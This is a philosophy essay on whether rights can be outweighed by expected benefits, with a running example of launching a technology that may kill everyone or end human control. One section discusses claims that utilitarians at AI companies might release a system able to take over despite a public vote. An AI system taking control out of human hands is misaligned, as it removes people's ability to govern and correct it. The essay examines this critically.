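# Can rights be overridden by expected benefits? Self-defence, risk and technologies that threaten human freedom

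## What is a right, and what does it mean to override one?

A right is an entitlement. Some rights entitle their holders to act in a certain way, as a licence entitles its holder to drive. Others entitle their holders to have other people do something or refrain from doing it, as an employee's right to wages does. Rights matter in moral and political argument because most people who believe in them think they count for more than ordinary reasons. If a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a sixth person for the organs, the sixth person's right to life is supposed to forbid it, even though more people would survive.

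Philosophers have long asked what happens to a right when very large stakes weigh against it, mostly using small-scale cases such as runaway trolleys, tanks and cabins in the snow. Nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and advanced AI raise the same question on a large scale. All three have defenders who point to large benefits, and all three carry some chance of killing people or ending their control over their own lives.

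In the launch example, a deliberately simple case, everyone alive has exactly 40 years left. A developer has built a system that will give each person another 20 years if it works and kill everyone at once if it fails. The probability of failure is p. The developer can switch it on now and has not asked anyone. In a variant, people live out their 40 years if the system fails, but it runs the world from then on, and nothing that voters, courts or parliaments decide has any effect.

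The usual argument for launching is a calculation of expected benefit: take the value of each possible result, multiply it by its probability, and add up the products, with bad results as negative numbers. For each person success is worth 20 years and failure costs 40, so the expected benefit in years is

20 × (1 − p) − 40 × p = 20 − 60p

At p = 10% that comes to 14 years per person, and the figure stays positive until p reaches one third. Many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty to halt work on AI far more capable than humans.

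The 14 years are an average of two outcomes, one in which everyone gains 20 years and one in which everyone loses 40. The sum also covers only people now alive, and anyone who adds the generations that an extinction would prevent will accept only a far smaller p. In the loss-of-control variant nobody loses any years, so counting years favours launching at any p short of certain failure, which shows only that years are the wrong unit there. The result of the calculation would also be the same whether or not people have a right that the developer leave the switch alone.

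### Claims, liberties, powers and immunities

Whether they have such a right depends partly on what the word "right" means. In *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (1913), the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished four things that lawyers conflate when they use the word, and moral philosophers have since adopted his scheme.

An employee has a claim-right to her wages: her employer has a duty to her to pay them. In general, A has a claim-right that B do something exactly when B has a duty to A to do it. The match has no exceptions because Hohfeld built it into the definition. He noticed that even people who use "right" very loosely expect to find a duty on the other side, and he kept the strict sense of the word for rights that have one. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off, and these are one fact described from two ends. The philosopher Judith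 Jarvis Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, writes it as an equivalence:

C(X,Y) p ⇔ D(Y,X) p

X has a claim against Y that p be true if and only if Y owes X a duty that Y fulfils exactly when p is true.

A liberty, which Hohfeld called a "privilege", is much weaker, because it is only the absence of a duty. Someone who finds a shell on the beach is at liberty to pick it up, since she has no duty to leave it there, but someone else may be at liberty to take it first. Thomson borrows a case of Hohfeld's in which C owns a salad and tells D he may eat it. D now has a right to eat the salad, but if he loses his appetite, C has not failed to give him anything. D's liberty does not correspond to any duty of C's, because one person's lack of a duty cannot by itself impose a duty on anyone else.

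Feinberg (1977) points out in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* that Hobbes treated the right to defend one's life as a mere liberty. On this view, a condemned prisoner has no duty to cooperate with the hangman, and the hangman has no duty to spare him. If the people in the launch example have only this liberty, they may try to stop the developer, the developer may try to launch, and neither side wrongs the other. Anyone who thinks the launch would wrong them must hold that they also have a claim-right that the developer not kill them.

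A power is an ability to change somebody's claims, liberties or duties, including one's own. A person who makes a promise gives someone else a claim, and a homeowner who invites a neighbour in waives her claim that he stay out. A person has an immunity when someone else lacks such a power over her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the example of the US Congress, which has no power to impose on Americans a duty to kneel daily before a cross, so each citizen has an immunity against Congress imposing that duty.

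Consent, then, is the exercise of a power. Each person could waive her claim against the developer, but nobody has, because the developer didn't ask anyone. If people also have an immunity here, neither the developer nor a parliament can waive the claim on their behalf. The loss-of-control variant concerns powers more directly. People who live through a failed launch of that kind might, morally speaking, keep all their powers to vote, legislate and repeal, but using those powers would no longer change anything.

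### Breaking into the cabin

Even if people do have a claim-right that the developer not kill them, it does not immediately follow that the launch is wrong. The standard illustration is a case of Feinberg's. A backpacker caught in an unexpected blizzard in high mountains finds a locked, empty cabin and breaks a window to get in. She shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Surely she may do all this, yet almost everyone would agree that she owes the owner for the window, the food and the furniture. Feinberg thinks this debt needs explaining. If the owner had no right that she keep out, he might deserve her sympathy, but she could hardly have a duty to compensate him.

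Thomson (1977), in *Self-Defense and Rights*, distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. If someone has a right that p be the case, another person infringes it by making p false. To violate a right is to infringe it wrongly. The backpacker infringed the owner's right but did not violate it. Soriano, in *Resolving Conflicts of Rights*, contrasts this case with a hiker who does the same things on a sunny day, for comfort, and so both infringes and violates the right. To override a right is therefore to infringe it with sufficient justification, and an absolute right is one that nobody may infringe, whatever the justification.

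Thomson and Feinberg apply the distinction to killing too. In one case, an attacker ties a child to the front of a tank and drives it at someone who has nowhere to hide but has an anti-tank gun. Both think the defender may fire. Feinberg adds that the defender owes the attacker nothing afterwards but has a strong obligation to make amends in some way to the child's parents.

Thomson later argued that a claim makes demands on people even before they infringe it. Her example is a manufacturer who contracts to deliver 100 widgets on Friday to each of two companies, then learns that a supplier has let her down and she can make only 100. Even if none of this is her fault, she must warn both companies, try to buy a release from one of them, and compensate whichever goes short. It would be hard to explain why she must negotiate with both if only one had a claim against her.

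By that standard, the launch is a very unusual override. The developer has time to ask for a release but does not ask. According to Chapman's summary in *NOMOS XXXIII*, the philosopher Loren Lomasky holds that the backpacker's justified break-in leaves a moral imbalance that only compensation can correct. If the launch fails, nobody survives to pay or receive compensation, so the developer has to provide anything it owes people beforehand.

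### Did the owner have a right against the hiker at all?

In *Specifying Absolute Rights* (1995), Shafer-Landau argues that this description of the cabin case is mistaken. He sets the case out as four statements that cannot all be true: the owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin; everyone else therefore has a duty not to use it without permission; it is therefore impermissible for anyone else to do so; but the hiker may use it. Feinberg and Thomson have to deny that the third statement follows from the second, by allowing that a person can permissibly fail in a duty. Shafer-Landau thinks this makes no sense, since a full-fledged duty not to do something just is a prohibition on doing it. He instead rejects the first statement, arguing that the owner has a narrower right, to exclusive use of the cabin except in certain kinds of emergency, which the hiker does not infringe. On this view,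 which philosophers call specificationism, a properly stated right includes its own exceptions and is absolute within those limits.

Thomson had already objected that such rights explain nothing. If a person's only right is that others not kill him wrongly, nobody can explain why a particular killing is permissible by saying that it infringes no right of his. In her words, "One does not mind all circles, but this circle is too small." The exceptions could instead be listed in factual terms (a person has no right if he is attacking somebody, strapped to the attacker's tank, or standing on the wrong bit of track), but this hardly helps if the only way to draw up the list is to work out first which killings are permissible. Shafer-Landau answers that the exceptions might be few and general, and that his opponents have the same work to do anyway, since they must weigh the hiker's life against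 the owner's property before they can call the infringement justified. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that his account is no worse than theirs.

The argument over compensation is more evenly balanced. Thomson took the debt to show "conclusively" that the owner's right was still in force. Shafer-Landau offers a counterexample in each direction. A driver who fills up at a petrol station owes money without having infringed anyone's right. And someone who crosses a neighbour's lawn to save a drowning child has, on Thomson's account, infringed a right, but surely owes no compensation. Soriano replies to the petrol case that the infringement account says only that infringement leads to compensation, not that compensation implies infringement. That defence concedes too much, because Thomson and Feinberg do infer the right from the debt. A better answer is that the station owner agreed to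 exchange petrol for money, while the cabin owner made no such agreement. The lawn case is harder to answer, though perhaps the rescuer owes an explanation or an apology, which Soriano counts as a form of compensation. Shafer-Landau is still right that something other than an infringed right could ground the hiker's debt, such as a general rule that people who take things without asking must pay, justified by the bad results of letting them off. So the debt is evidence for Thomson's account but doesn't prove it.

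The choice between the infringement account and specificationism makes little difference to what people may do. Shafer-Landau himself calls specificationism normatively neutral. Someone who thinks the launch is fine at p = 1% can say that it overrides everybody's right, or that nobody ever had a right against launches that safe. The accounts differ over what the developer owes people. On the infringement account, people who never agreed to the launch have grounds for complaint even if it is justified, and by default the developer owes them a request for release and, where possible, compensation. A specificationist can arrive at the same obligations, but needs a separate argument for each.

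Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, thinks people legitimately talk about both contributory and resultant rights but get into trouble by mixing them up. Contributory rights are weighty moral reasons that usually decide a question but can be outweighed. A resultant right is what a person is entitled to after everything relevant has been considered, so nothing is left that could defeat it. Contributory rights can be stated briefly ("freedom of speech"), while resultant rights need so many qualifications that few people could state them in full. Brink treats the contributory kind as primary, partly because someone who cites a right to justify a verdict is arguing in a circle if the right is simply the verdict.

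Arguments about the launch can go wrong by confusing contributory rights, which are weighed against other considerations, with resultant rights, which hold after the weighing is done. "People have a right to life, so nobody may launch" treats a contributory right as a resultant one without any weighing. "The launch is justified, so it infringes nobody's rights" assumes that without a resultant right there is no contributory right either, and so overlooks what is owed to the people whose rights are infringed. The question of whether expected benefits can override a right concerns contributory rights, because a resultant right has already been weighed against those benefits.

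### How much a right might weigh

Consequentialists hold that what is right depends, directly or indirectly, only on the value of outcomes, so for them a right has no independent weight. They can still believe in rights. John Stuart Mill defined a person's right as a valid claim on society to protect him in the possession of something, and thought that whether society ought to protect it depends on utility. But if rights rest on good results, a developer who knew that launching would produce the best results, including for future generations, would need some further consequentialist reason to hold back.

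A second answer is the threshold view, on which a right cannot be overridden for ordinary gains but can be when enough is at stake. In Thomson's version, which she calls the Tradeoff Idea, infringing a claim is permissible when, and only when, doing so would bring about "sufficiently much more good" than respecting it would. Classical utilitarianism differs in requiring only a slightly better result, and in holding that one *ought* then to infringe the claim, not just that one may. The Tradeoff Idea by itself does not settle whether an expected 14 years each is sufficiently much more good. Brink, who shares the general outlook, doubts that there is any precise point at which a right can be overridden.

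Others hold that some rights are absolute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Gewirth argued that everyone has at least one absolute right, the right not to become the victim of a "homicidal project". The obvious challenge is whether a person may kill one to save a billion. Shafer-Landau says that all rights are absolute, but on his view an absolute right may protect people less than it would on Gewirth's. Specificationism would allow someone to add "unless the expected benefit is large enough" to the right to life as one more exception, and the right would still be absolute but give very little protection. Whether a right is absolute is therefore worth arguing about only if the right has no such clause.

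The launch example raises a further difficulty for each of these answers. At p = 10%, the launch will most likely kill nobody, and exposing people to a chance of death may not infringe their claim that others not kill them.

### The state can override rights too

So far the developer has been the one overriding the public's rights. A state that stops the launch may also be overriding rights, for the sake of safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. It acknowledges that the world would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and that the agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though it says the present course opens more.

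Such a ban may not override the developer's rights. If launching would wrong everyone on Earth, the developer was never at liberty to launch, so a ban takes away nothing he was entitled to do. This argument needs qualifying, because people can have a claim against interference even when they act badly, as rowdy protesters near a Remembrance Day service may. But such a claim seems unlikely to cover an act that might kill the people interfering.

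People who would have lived longer if the launch had succeeded might cite their own right to life. Feinberg's version of that right includes rescue from impending death, but it requires others to attempt a rescue only when they can do so without danger to themselves, and the launch endangers everybody.

The stronger complaints would come from bystanders. To enforce a ban, a state might inspect laboratories, seize computers or read private messages. Most of the people affected would have had no part in any launch, which puts them in the cabin owner's position. States have also badly misjudged this kind of necessity. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), a challenge to the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, the Supreme Court required the government to show "pressing public necessity" and then upheld the internment, a result Brink calls regrettable.

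Unlike the cabin owner, such bystanders cannot count on compensation. *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* points out that American law routinely compensates people when the state rightly takes their property, but that Barbara Grutter received nothing when the University of Michigan Law School rejected her under an admissions policy that took account of race. The Supreme Court implicitly accepted that the school had denied her right to equal protection, and held that it had done so rightly. If courts followed the same pattern in enforcing a ban on the launch, citizens could expect payment if the state seized their computers, but probably not if it read their messages.

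## Are any rights absolute?

The usual argument against absolute rights is that, for any right, we can imagine a case in which respecting it leads to a terrible disaster. People ought to prevent the disaster, so the right must be overridden. Gewirth (1981), in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?*, pointed out that an absolutist can argue in the other direction. If an act is so evil that nobody ought ever to do it, then a right against that act can never be overridden. The two arguments rest on incompatible assumptions, and which one is correct depends on whether any act is that evil.

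Gewirth's candidate for an absolute right is a mother's right not to be tortured to death by her son. He imagines terrorists who threaten to destroy a large city with nuclear weapons unless Abrams, a young lawyer who lives there, publicly tortures his mother to death. The threat is credible, because a leading scientist has confirmed that the weapons are real and the terrorists have already murdered several other prominent residents. Gewirth holds that Abrams must refuse, because torturing her would be an ultimate betrayal and would use her merely as a means to other people's safety.

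Gewirth also limits the exceptions that a specificationist may write into an absolute right. He allows a right to be narrow only if its description is one that ordinary people would recognise, is justified by a valid moral principle, and doesn't mention disastrous consequences. The mother's right meets these conditions, but a right to life "unless the expected benefit is large enough" does not.

### Who kills the people in the city?

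The many thousands of people in the city also have rights to life, and Gewirth thinks an absolutist has to show that Abrams does not violate those rights by refusing. For Gewirth, it is not enough that Abrams does not intend the deaths, because manufacturers who put carcinogens in food do not intend deaths either, and they are still responsible for the deaths they have good reason to expect. It is also not enough that Abrams only lets people die, because the same is true of someone who refuses to throw a rope to a drowning man. An absolutist could reply that respect for persons comes before avoiding bad consequences, but letting a person die may itself be a failure of respect.

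Gewirth thinks Abrams is excused because the terrorists act after he does. He calls this the principle of the intervening action. If A's act or omission leads to a harm only because B then acts, B alone is responsible, provided that B knows the circumstances and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. Gewirth argues that the opponents who intervened were responsible for the riots and deaths that followed civil rights demonstrations, although critics blamed Martin Luther King. In the same way, the terrorists, not Abrams, would violate the residents' rights, so those rights can be as absolute as his mother's.

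The King case is convincing, but the principle of the intervening action also supports conclusions that Gewirth rejects. He agrees that if someone threatens to kill innocent hostages unless we break a fairly unimportant promise, we obviously ought to break it. Yet the killer would also act after we refused in that case, and would bear all the responsibility for the deaths. Gewirth distinguishes this case from the mother's because a right to life ranks above a minor promise, while the mother's right ranks equally with each resident's. He holds that nobody may violate one right to protect others of the same rank, however many there are. People who believe in thresholds deny this, and the principle gives them no reason to change their minds.

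The principle also depends on there being a wrongdoer to blame. Suppose instead that an epidemic threatens the city, and somehow only the mother's death by torture would stop it. Nobody acts after Abrams refuses, so by Gewirth's reasoning about the drowning man, Abrams would share responsibility for the deaths. Most people who think he must refuse the terrorists will probably think he must refuse here as well, which suggests that the terrorists' guilt was never the real reason. This matters for technology because the expected benefit is often relief from disease or ageing. People who block the launch leave everyone to die after 40 years, and no other wrongdoer causes those deaths.

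Gewirth also makes the more practical argument that nobody can trust such terrorists to keep their word, and that giving in invites further demands, as when Hitler went on from Austria to Czechoslovakia and then to Poland. He concludes that Abrams should refuse while the authorities negotiate and hunt for the gang. This is good advice because it makes the destruction of the city less certain, but an absolute right is supposed to hold even when it is certain.

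Gewirth moves from the mother's case to the broader right of every innocent person not to become the intended victim of a homicidal project. He counts deaths that the planner merely foresees as intended, unless another person's intervening action causes them. A project, for him, is a deliberate design, so the right does not bind the driver of a runaway trolley who must suddenly choose between killing one person and killing five. The launch is deliberate, and no other person acts between the flick of the switch and the deaths. It is less clear that the launch is homicidal, because Gewirth's manufacturers have good reason to believe that people will die, while a developer who puts p at 10% believes that probably nobody will.

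### Killing on purpose

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person, whatever is at stake. In 1956 she opposed Oxford University's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had approved the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Truman had civilians killed to make Japan surrender, so in her view he had committed murder, however many lives the surrender saved.

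Nobody could live by an absolute ban on *causing* innocent deaths. Doctors could not prescribe any drug that occasionally kills a patient, and an army defending its country could hardly ever fire. Anscombe's absolutism is workable because of the doctrine of double effect, which is long established in Catholic theology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, the doctrine categorically forbids people to intend an evil such as the death of an innocent person, whether as an end or as a means. If they only risk or predict the death, good enough consequences may justify the act. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender needs the bombs to hurt people, whereas one who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill the family next door, would be glad to find the house empty. The doctrine also means that the prohibition cannot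 conflict with itself, since it is always possible to intend nobody's death.

But the developer in the launch example does not intend anybody's death either. The plan is to give everyone 20 more years, and it fails if people die. Anscombe's prohibition therefore does not apply to the launch, whether p is 1% or 60%. Nor does it apply to the variant in which people lose control of their world, so long as the developer does not want them to. A believer in double effect can still call the launch reckless because the possible good is too small to justify the danger. But she then has to weigh the good against the danger, as any defender of the threshold view would, and the absolute prohibition plays no part in her judgement.

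A strict ban on intending to kill innocent people, even conditionally, rules out nuclear deterrence. A government that sincerely threatens to destroy an enemy's cities if attacked has formed such an intention, even if the threat prevents a war and the missiles are never fired. Yet the same ban permits a launch with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, provided nobody intends the deaths. These verdicts are odd if rights are meant to protect the people who hold them, because those people would presumably care far more about how likely they are to die than about whether somebody meant to kill them.

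### Two courts that refused to weigh

Judges have sometimes had to decide such cases in practice. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to prevent this. Several frequent flyers, including lawyers and a pilot, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the Act would let the state kill them if hijackers took over their plane.

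In February 2006 the court struck the provision down on two grounds. The federal parliament had no power to give the armed forces this task, and shooting down a plane with innocent people on board would infringe their right to life and their human dignity, which is inviolable under the German constitution. The court reasoned that passengers and crew in a hijacked plane are helpless, and that a state that killed them to save people on the ground would be treating them as mere objects of a rescue operation.

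The court rejected all the arguments from the government's side. The constitution protects a life however little of it remains, so the state could not justify killing the passengers by saying they would soon die anyway. Officials acting in a hurry on patchy information might also be wrong about what was going to happen. Nobody could seriously claim that people who buy a plane ticket agree to let the air force shoot them down. The state had a duty to protect people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution permits. The court saw no such objection to shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board, since they could save themselves by giving up the attack.

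This goes further than Anscombe's prohibition. A defender of the Act could say that the air force aims to stop the plane and merely foresees the passengers' deaths, but the court's reasoning largely rules out that excuse. It also fits poorly with the tank case, in which Thomson and Feinberg let the defender fire although a child is strapped to the front. Perhaps a state needs a better excuse than a person fighting for her own life does. The judges did not decide what would be permissible against attacks meant to destroy the state and its whole legal order, which the Act did not deal with. The court's refusal to weigh lives therefore covers a plane heading for a stadium, but not necessarily something as bad as a failed launch.

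The European Court of Human Rights dealt with torture in *Gäfgen v. Germany*. In 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student in Frankfurt, killed an 11-year-old boy, hid the body and demanded a ransom of one million euros. Police watched him collect the money and arrested him. They believed the boy was still alive, but Gäfgen would not tell them where he was. The deputy chief of the Frankfurt police had an officer threaten him with severe pain, and Gäfgen soon told them where the body was. German courts later convicted both policemen but gave them only suspended fines.

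The court's Grand Chamber ruled in June 2010 that the threat was inhuman treatment, which the European Convention on Human Rights forbids without exception, though it did not classify the threat as torture. The judges accepted that the police had been trying to save a child. They held that neither this motive nor anything Gäfgen had done made a difference, because the reasons for making the right absolute rule out weighing it against other interests. They also thought the suspended fines were far too light. Gäfgen's murder conviction stood because it rested on a new confession he made at his trial.

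Gäfgen was guilty, so his right was in one way stronger than the one Gewirth claims for Abrams's mother, who is innocent. But both rulings concern officials who deliberately harm particular people, and a state can always comply with a rule against that by doing nothing. A legal system can prohibit some deliberate acts absolutely and still weigh risks against benefits, as Germany does when it lets people drive, knowing that thousands will die on the roads.

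### Absolute rights and small chances

A believer in absolute rights might want to say more about risk than this, but in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue that there is no good way to do so. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting him will save them. You cannot be sure whether he is doing it on purpose. If he is, you may shoot him, but if he has no idea what he is doing, he is innocent and the theory absolutely forbids you to kill him.

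If the theory forbids any act that has *any* chance of killing an innocent person, you may not shoot, or even drive to the shops, and it is hard to think of anything you may do. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) makes the same point about promises, since anything you do today might break a promise you have forgotten. If the theory instead forbids only acts that are *certain* to kill an innocent person, the prohibition almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.

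The remaining option is a limit. Say that you may not shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent exceeds 5%, and that you ought to shoot, to save the ten, if it is lower. Now there are two skiers on different slopes, each about to bury ten people, and each has an independent 3% chance of being innocent. You ought to shoot one, and you ought to shoot the other. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

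1 − 0.97 × 0.97 = 5.9%

so you must not shoot both. With a hundred such skiers the chance rises to about 95%.

One could add up the risks each person takes, so that someone who has shot the first skier may not shoot the second. Huemer applies this idea to criminal trials. Anscombe also held that nobody may knowingly punish an innocent person, and any court that convicts on less than absolute certainty will eventually punish one. If jurors had to count the risks they had already taken, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury. Someone who had previously helped to convict a defendant with a 4% chance of being innocent might need much stronger evidence in the next trial than the juror beside her. If jurors had to count the risks taken by other juries too, the country would soon have to stop convicting anyone.

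Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) give a better reply in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*. They base the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than a 3% chance of being killed while innocent, so neither can object, and no individual faces the combined risk of 5.9%. The two permissions can therefore be combined.

This reply also handles a variant that is a problem for other defences of a limit. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) suggests that absolutists should assess each choice separately. He concludes that if one bullet would kill both skiers, you may fire it only if you could also have shot them one at a time, which he admits is extremely counterintuitive. If the risk to each person is what counts, it makes no difference whether you use one bullet or two.

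But counting the risk to each person also has strange results. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war in two ways, this time with a risk limit of 10%. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each person in the cities faces a 10% risk, which is within the limit, so on this view only the man can object and the soldier has to destroy a city.

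The reply has another weakness when applied to large technologies. It works for the skiers because the two shots endanger different people. Huemer notes that the paradox returns when two acts endanger the same person, though such cases are rarer. They are the normal case for technologies that could kill everyone. If two developers each launch a system with a 3% chance of failure, every person on Earth faces a 5.9% chance of dying, even though each launch alone is within the limit. Someone has to count the risks together, and then it matters a great deal who launched first.

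In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend an absolutism about value, which holds, for instance, that no number of mild headaches matters as much as one life. They argue that orthodox expected utility theory, which absolutists are supposed to be unable to use, can handle this view under risk if each further headache adds less than the one before and the total never reaches a certain ceiling. If a life has a value of 100 and the ceiling for headaches is 5, a certain death outweighs any number of headaches, and so does a 6% chance of death, which counts for 6. A 3% chance counts for only 3, so enough headaches can outweigh it. The 5% threshold no longer looks arbitrary, because it follows from how much the two things matter.

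The pair of acts is still awkward, because two 3% risks to different people count for 6 together, which no number of headaches can justify, although each risk might be justified by itself. Adding the benefits of all the headache cures into one running total removes the contradiction, since the second act is wrong once the first has used up most of the available value. But then whether you may help people today depends on how many headaches you have already cured. In *Morality Under Risk* (2018), Lee-Stronach grants that the solution needs a principled account of whether morality assesses single acts or whole sequences. He also argues that Jackson and Smith are right about theories that forbid an act whatever the alternatives, but that few if any absolutists hold such a theory.

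Lazar and Lee-Stronach defend a kind of absolutism, but it would not support an absolute right against the launch. Their view protects lives against much lesser goods, whereas the launch offers more years of life. It would be odd to claim that 20 more years for everyone on Earth can never add up to more than a small fraction of the value of one life.

Tarsney, who is otherwise fairly friendly to absolutists, gives an argument that seems harder to escape. Almost everyone agrees that a person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent stranger if this is certain to save ten others. If so, a thousand people may each do it, with different strangers and different groups of ten. If a thousand people may, then one person may do it a thousand times in her life, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons. She may surely press a master button that has the same effect as all thousand, and it seems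 she may do so even if it is the only button she has. Pressing it will save 10,000 people, but it is almost certain to kill somebody, and she can expect it to kill about ten. If the act doesn't become wrong when the number of deaths will be exactly ten rather than ten on average, or when she learns the victims' names, then she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, and absolutism is false.

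An absolutist has to reject one of the steps in this argument. Tarsney thinks the least bad one to reject is the step from a thousand choices to one. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch would presumably reject the step where the victims' names become known, since that is when particular people's risk jumps from 1% to 100%. That has some appeal, but it means that a person may kill ten strangers provided she takes care not to learn who they are. Regulators are often in roughly this position when they approve a vaccine or a new road, because they may be able to predict the number of deaths quite well, but not who will die.

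Huemer's solution is to deny that any right has infinite weight. If the reason against an act that is certain to infringe a right has weight W, the reason against an act with probability p of infringing it has weight p × W. W can be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it, and small risks still count against an act without ruling out every act that carries one. At p = 10%, everybody's right not to be killed would count against the launch with a tenth of its full weight, and the launch would be wrong if that tenth outweighed the chance of 20 more years each.

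## How large must a benefit be before a right gives way?

If rights have a large but finite weight, as Huemer proposes, somebody has to say how large. One way to put the question is as a multiple, k. A person may infringe a right only if

expected benefit ≥ k × expected harm

Act consequentialists, who judge each act by its results alone, set k at 1, and absolutists in effect make it infinite. Everyone else needs at least a rough value in between.

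In the launch example, each person's expected benefit is 20 years multiplied by the chance of success, and the expected harm is 40 years multiplied by the chance of failure. The launch therefore passes if

(1 − p) × 20 ≥ k × p × 40

which simplifies to

p ≤ 1 / (1 + 2k)

| k | Highest acceptable chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% |

At p = 10%, each person's expected gain is 18 years and the expected loss is 4, so the benefit is 4.5 times the harm. A surgeon who cuts up one patient to save five achieves a higher ratio, five to one, yet nearly everyone thinks he acts wrongly. If the reason is that five lives are not enough, then k is above 5, and p must be below about 9% for the launch to be permissible. Someone who condemns the surgeon but would launch at 10% has to find another difference between the two cases. It could be that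 the surgeon is certain to kill, or that he takes from one person to give to others, while the launch offers everybody the same gamble.

### Consequentialists who defend rights

A consequentialist who sets k at 1 can still condemn the surgeon. People who knew that doctors did such things would stay away from hospitals, and a surgeon who felt free to calculate would sometimes calculate badly. John Stuart Mill built his defence of rights on such considerations. In the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* he argued that security is the most vital human interest, because nobody can enjoy anything else for long without it. He concluded that the rules protecting it deserve much more force than rules about ordinary convenience. Mill still allowed exceptions. He thought it may be a duty to steal medicine to save a life, or to kidnap the only qualified doctor and make him treat the patient.

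Rule consequentialists go further and judge only rules by their results. They hold that an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. The usual objection is that this makes no sense when somebody knows that breaking a rule would have better results. Adding an exception for every such case turns the theory back into act consequentialism, but a rule consequentialist who allows no exceptions sacrifices people's welfare to a rule whose only purpose was to promote it.

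This objection has less force against the launch than against most examples, because the developer does not know that launching is best. He has an estimate of p, and probably a financial interest in its being low. Suppose ten developers have similar systems, and the accepted rule is that each may launch if he thinks the benefits exceed the harms. Then the most optimistic of the ten decides for everyone. A consequentialist who expects this will want a rule with a large safety margin, or one that takes the decision away from developers. In practice her k may be 100, even though she believes only outcomes matter.

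### An accusation against utilitarians at AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion*, published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, accused utilitarians at AI companies of endangering humanity. The essay is about total utilitarianism, which aims at the largest possible sum of wellbeing, regardless of who enjoys it. If AI systems become sentient, their wellbeing will count as much as anyone's on this view. They might also get far more pleasure than people do from the same resources, and exist in far greater numbers. In that case, a total utilitarian would have to prefer a universe full of blissful AIs to one full of humans. Philosophers have long objected to utilitarianism by imagining a similar creature, the "utility monster", which gets so much pleasure from resources that the theory would require giving it everything.

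Many utilitarians would still want to reserve something for humans. The essayists cite a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that discusses giving such beings 99.99% of resources and people the rest, but reply that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. If the public votes to keep humans in charge of AI, an employee who thinks this will prevent an enormous amount of happiness might release a system able to take over, accepting some risk of human extinction.

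As an account of the theory, this is largely right, and the launch example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that success would also create AI wellbeing worth V years for each person now alive. With k still at 1, the launch passes if

p ≤ (20 + V) / (60 + V)

If V is 1,000, a total utilitarian should launch even with a 96% chance of killing everyone. If the AIs would flourish after a failed launch too, the limit on p may disappear.

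A utilitarian would answer that the calculation leaves out the future people whom extinction would prevent. If failure also removes 1,000 years of future human wellbeing for each person now alive, and success adds only the original 20 years, the highest acceptable p is 20 / 1,060, or 1.9%. The same theory can recommend extreme recklessness or extreme caution, depending on what the future holds and whether that future depends on launching now. Usually it will not depend on that, because if happy AIs are worth creating, people can create them later, once they know whether AIs feel anything. A century's delay would lose little of a future that may last millions of years, while replacing humanity with machines that feel nothing would be an irreversible loss. A utilitarian who follows Mill will add that firm rules should restrain employees who would overrule a public vote based on their own calculations.

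These are good answers, but they work only if waiting is possible. If a vote would permanently rule out the happier universe, a total utilitarian has to say that a fairly large risk of human extinction is worth taking to keep that universe possible. She can still say that the case is unlikely, but she has no objection in principle to taking the risk.

The AI Frontiers essay's claims about people are much weaker. The essayists assert that a large fraction of the people who develop AI are utilitarians or lean that way. Their evidence is mainly that senior staff, above all at Anthropic, have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. These links include marriages and a shared house. The essayists also cite the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would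 be morally superior. That is one person's estimate, and someone could hold this view without being a utilitarian. The essayists concede that perhaps none of the employees they name would endorse extinction. The essay therefore gives some reason to think that the movement has influence at these companies, but hardly any reason to think that a particular person would take the gamble.

The remedies are also open to question. The essayists recommend Eigenism, a theory on which people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This explains why parents may put their children first, but it gives strangers little protection. A developer with few connections to people on other continents could give their deaths little weight, whereas a right not to be killed would protect them as much as it protects his friends. The essayists also want the government to block the influence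 of utilitarians inside AI companies once AI can do more of the research. Depending on how it did this, the government might penalise people for their moral beliefs because of harm they might do, and the expected benefit would again have to be large enough to justify overriding their rights.

### Fewer violations, or none by your own hand

A consequentialist could try to take rights more seriously by treating every violation of a right as a bad result and aiming for as few as possible. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and argued that it is wrong about what rights are. If the only way to prevent two murders is to commit one, a utilitarian of rights has to commit it. Nozick thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations.

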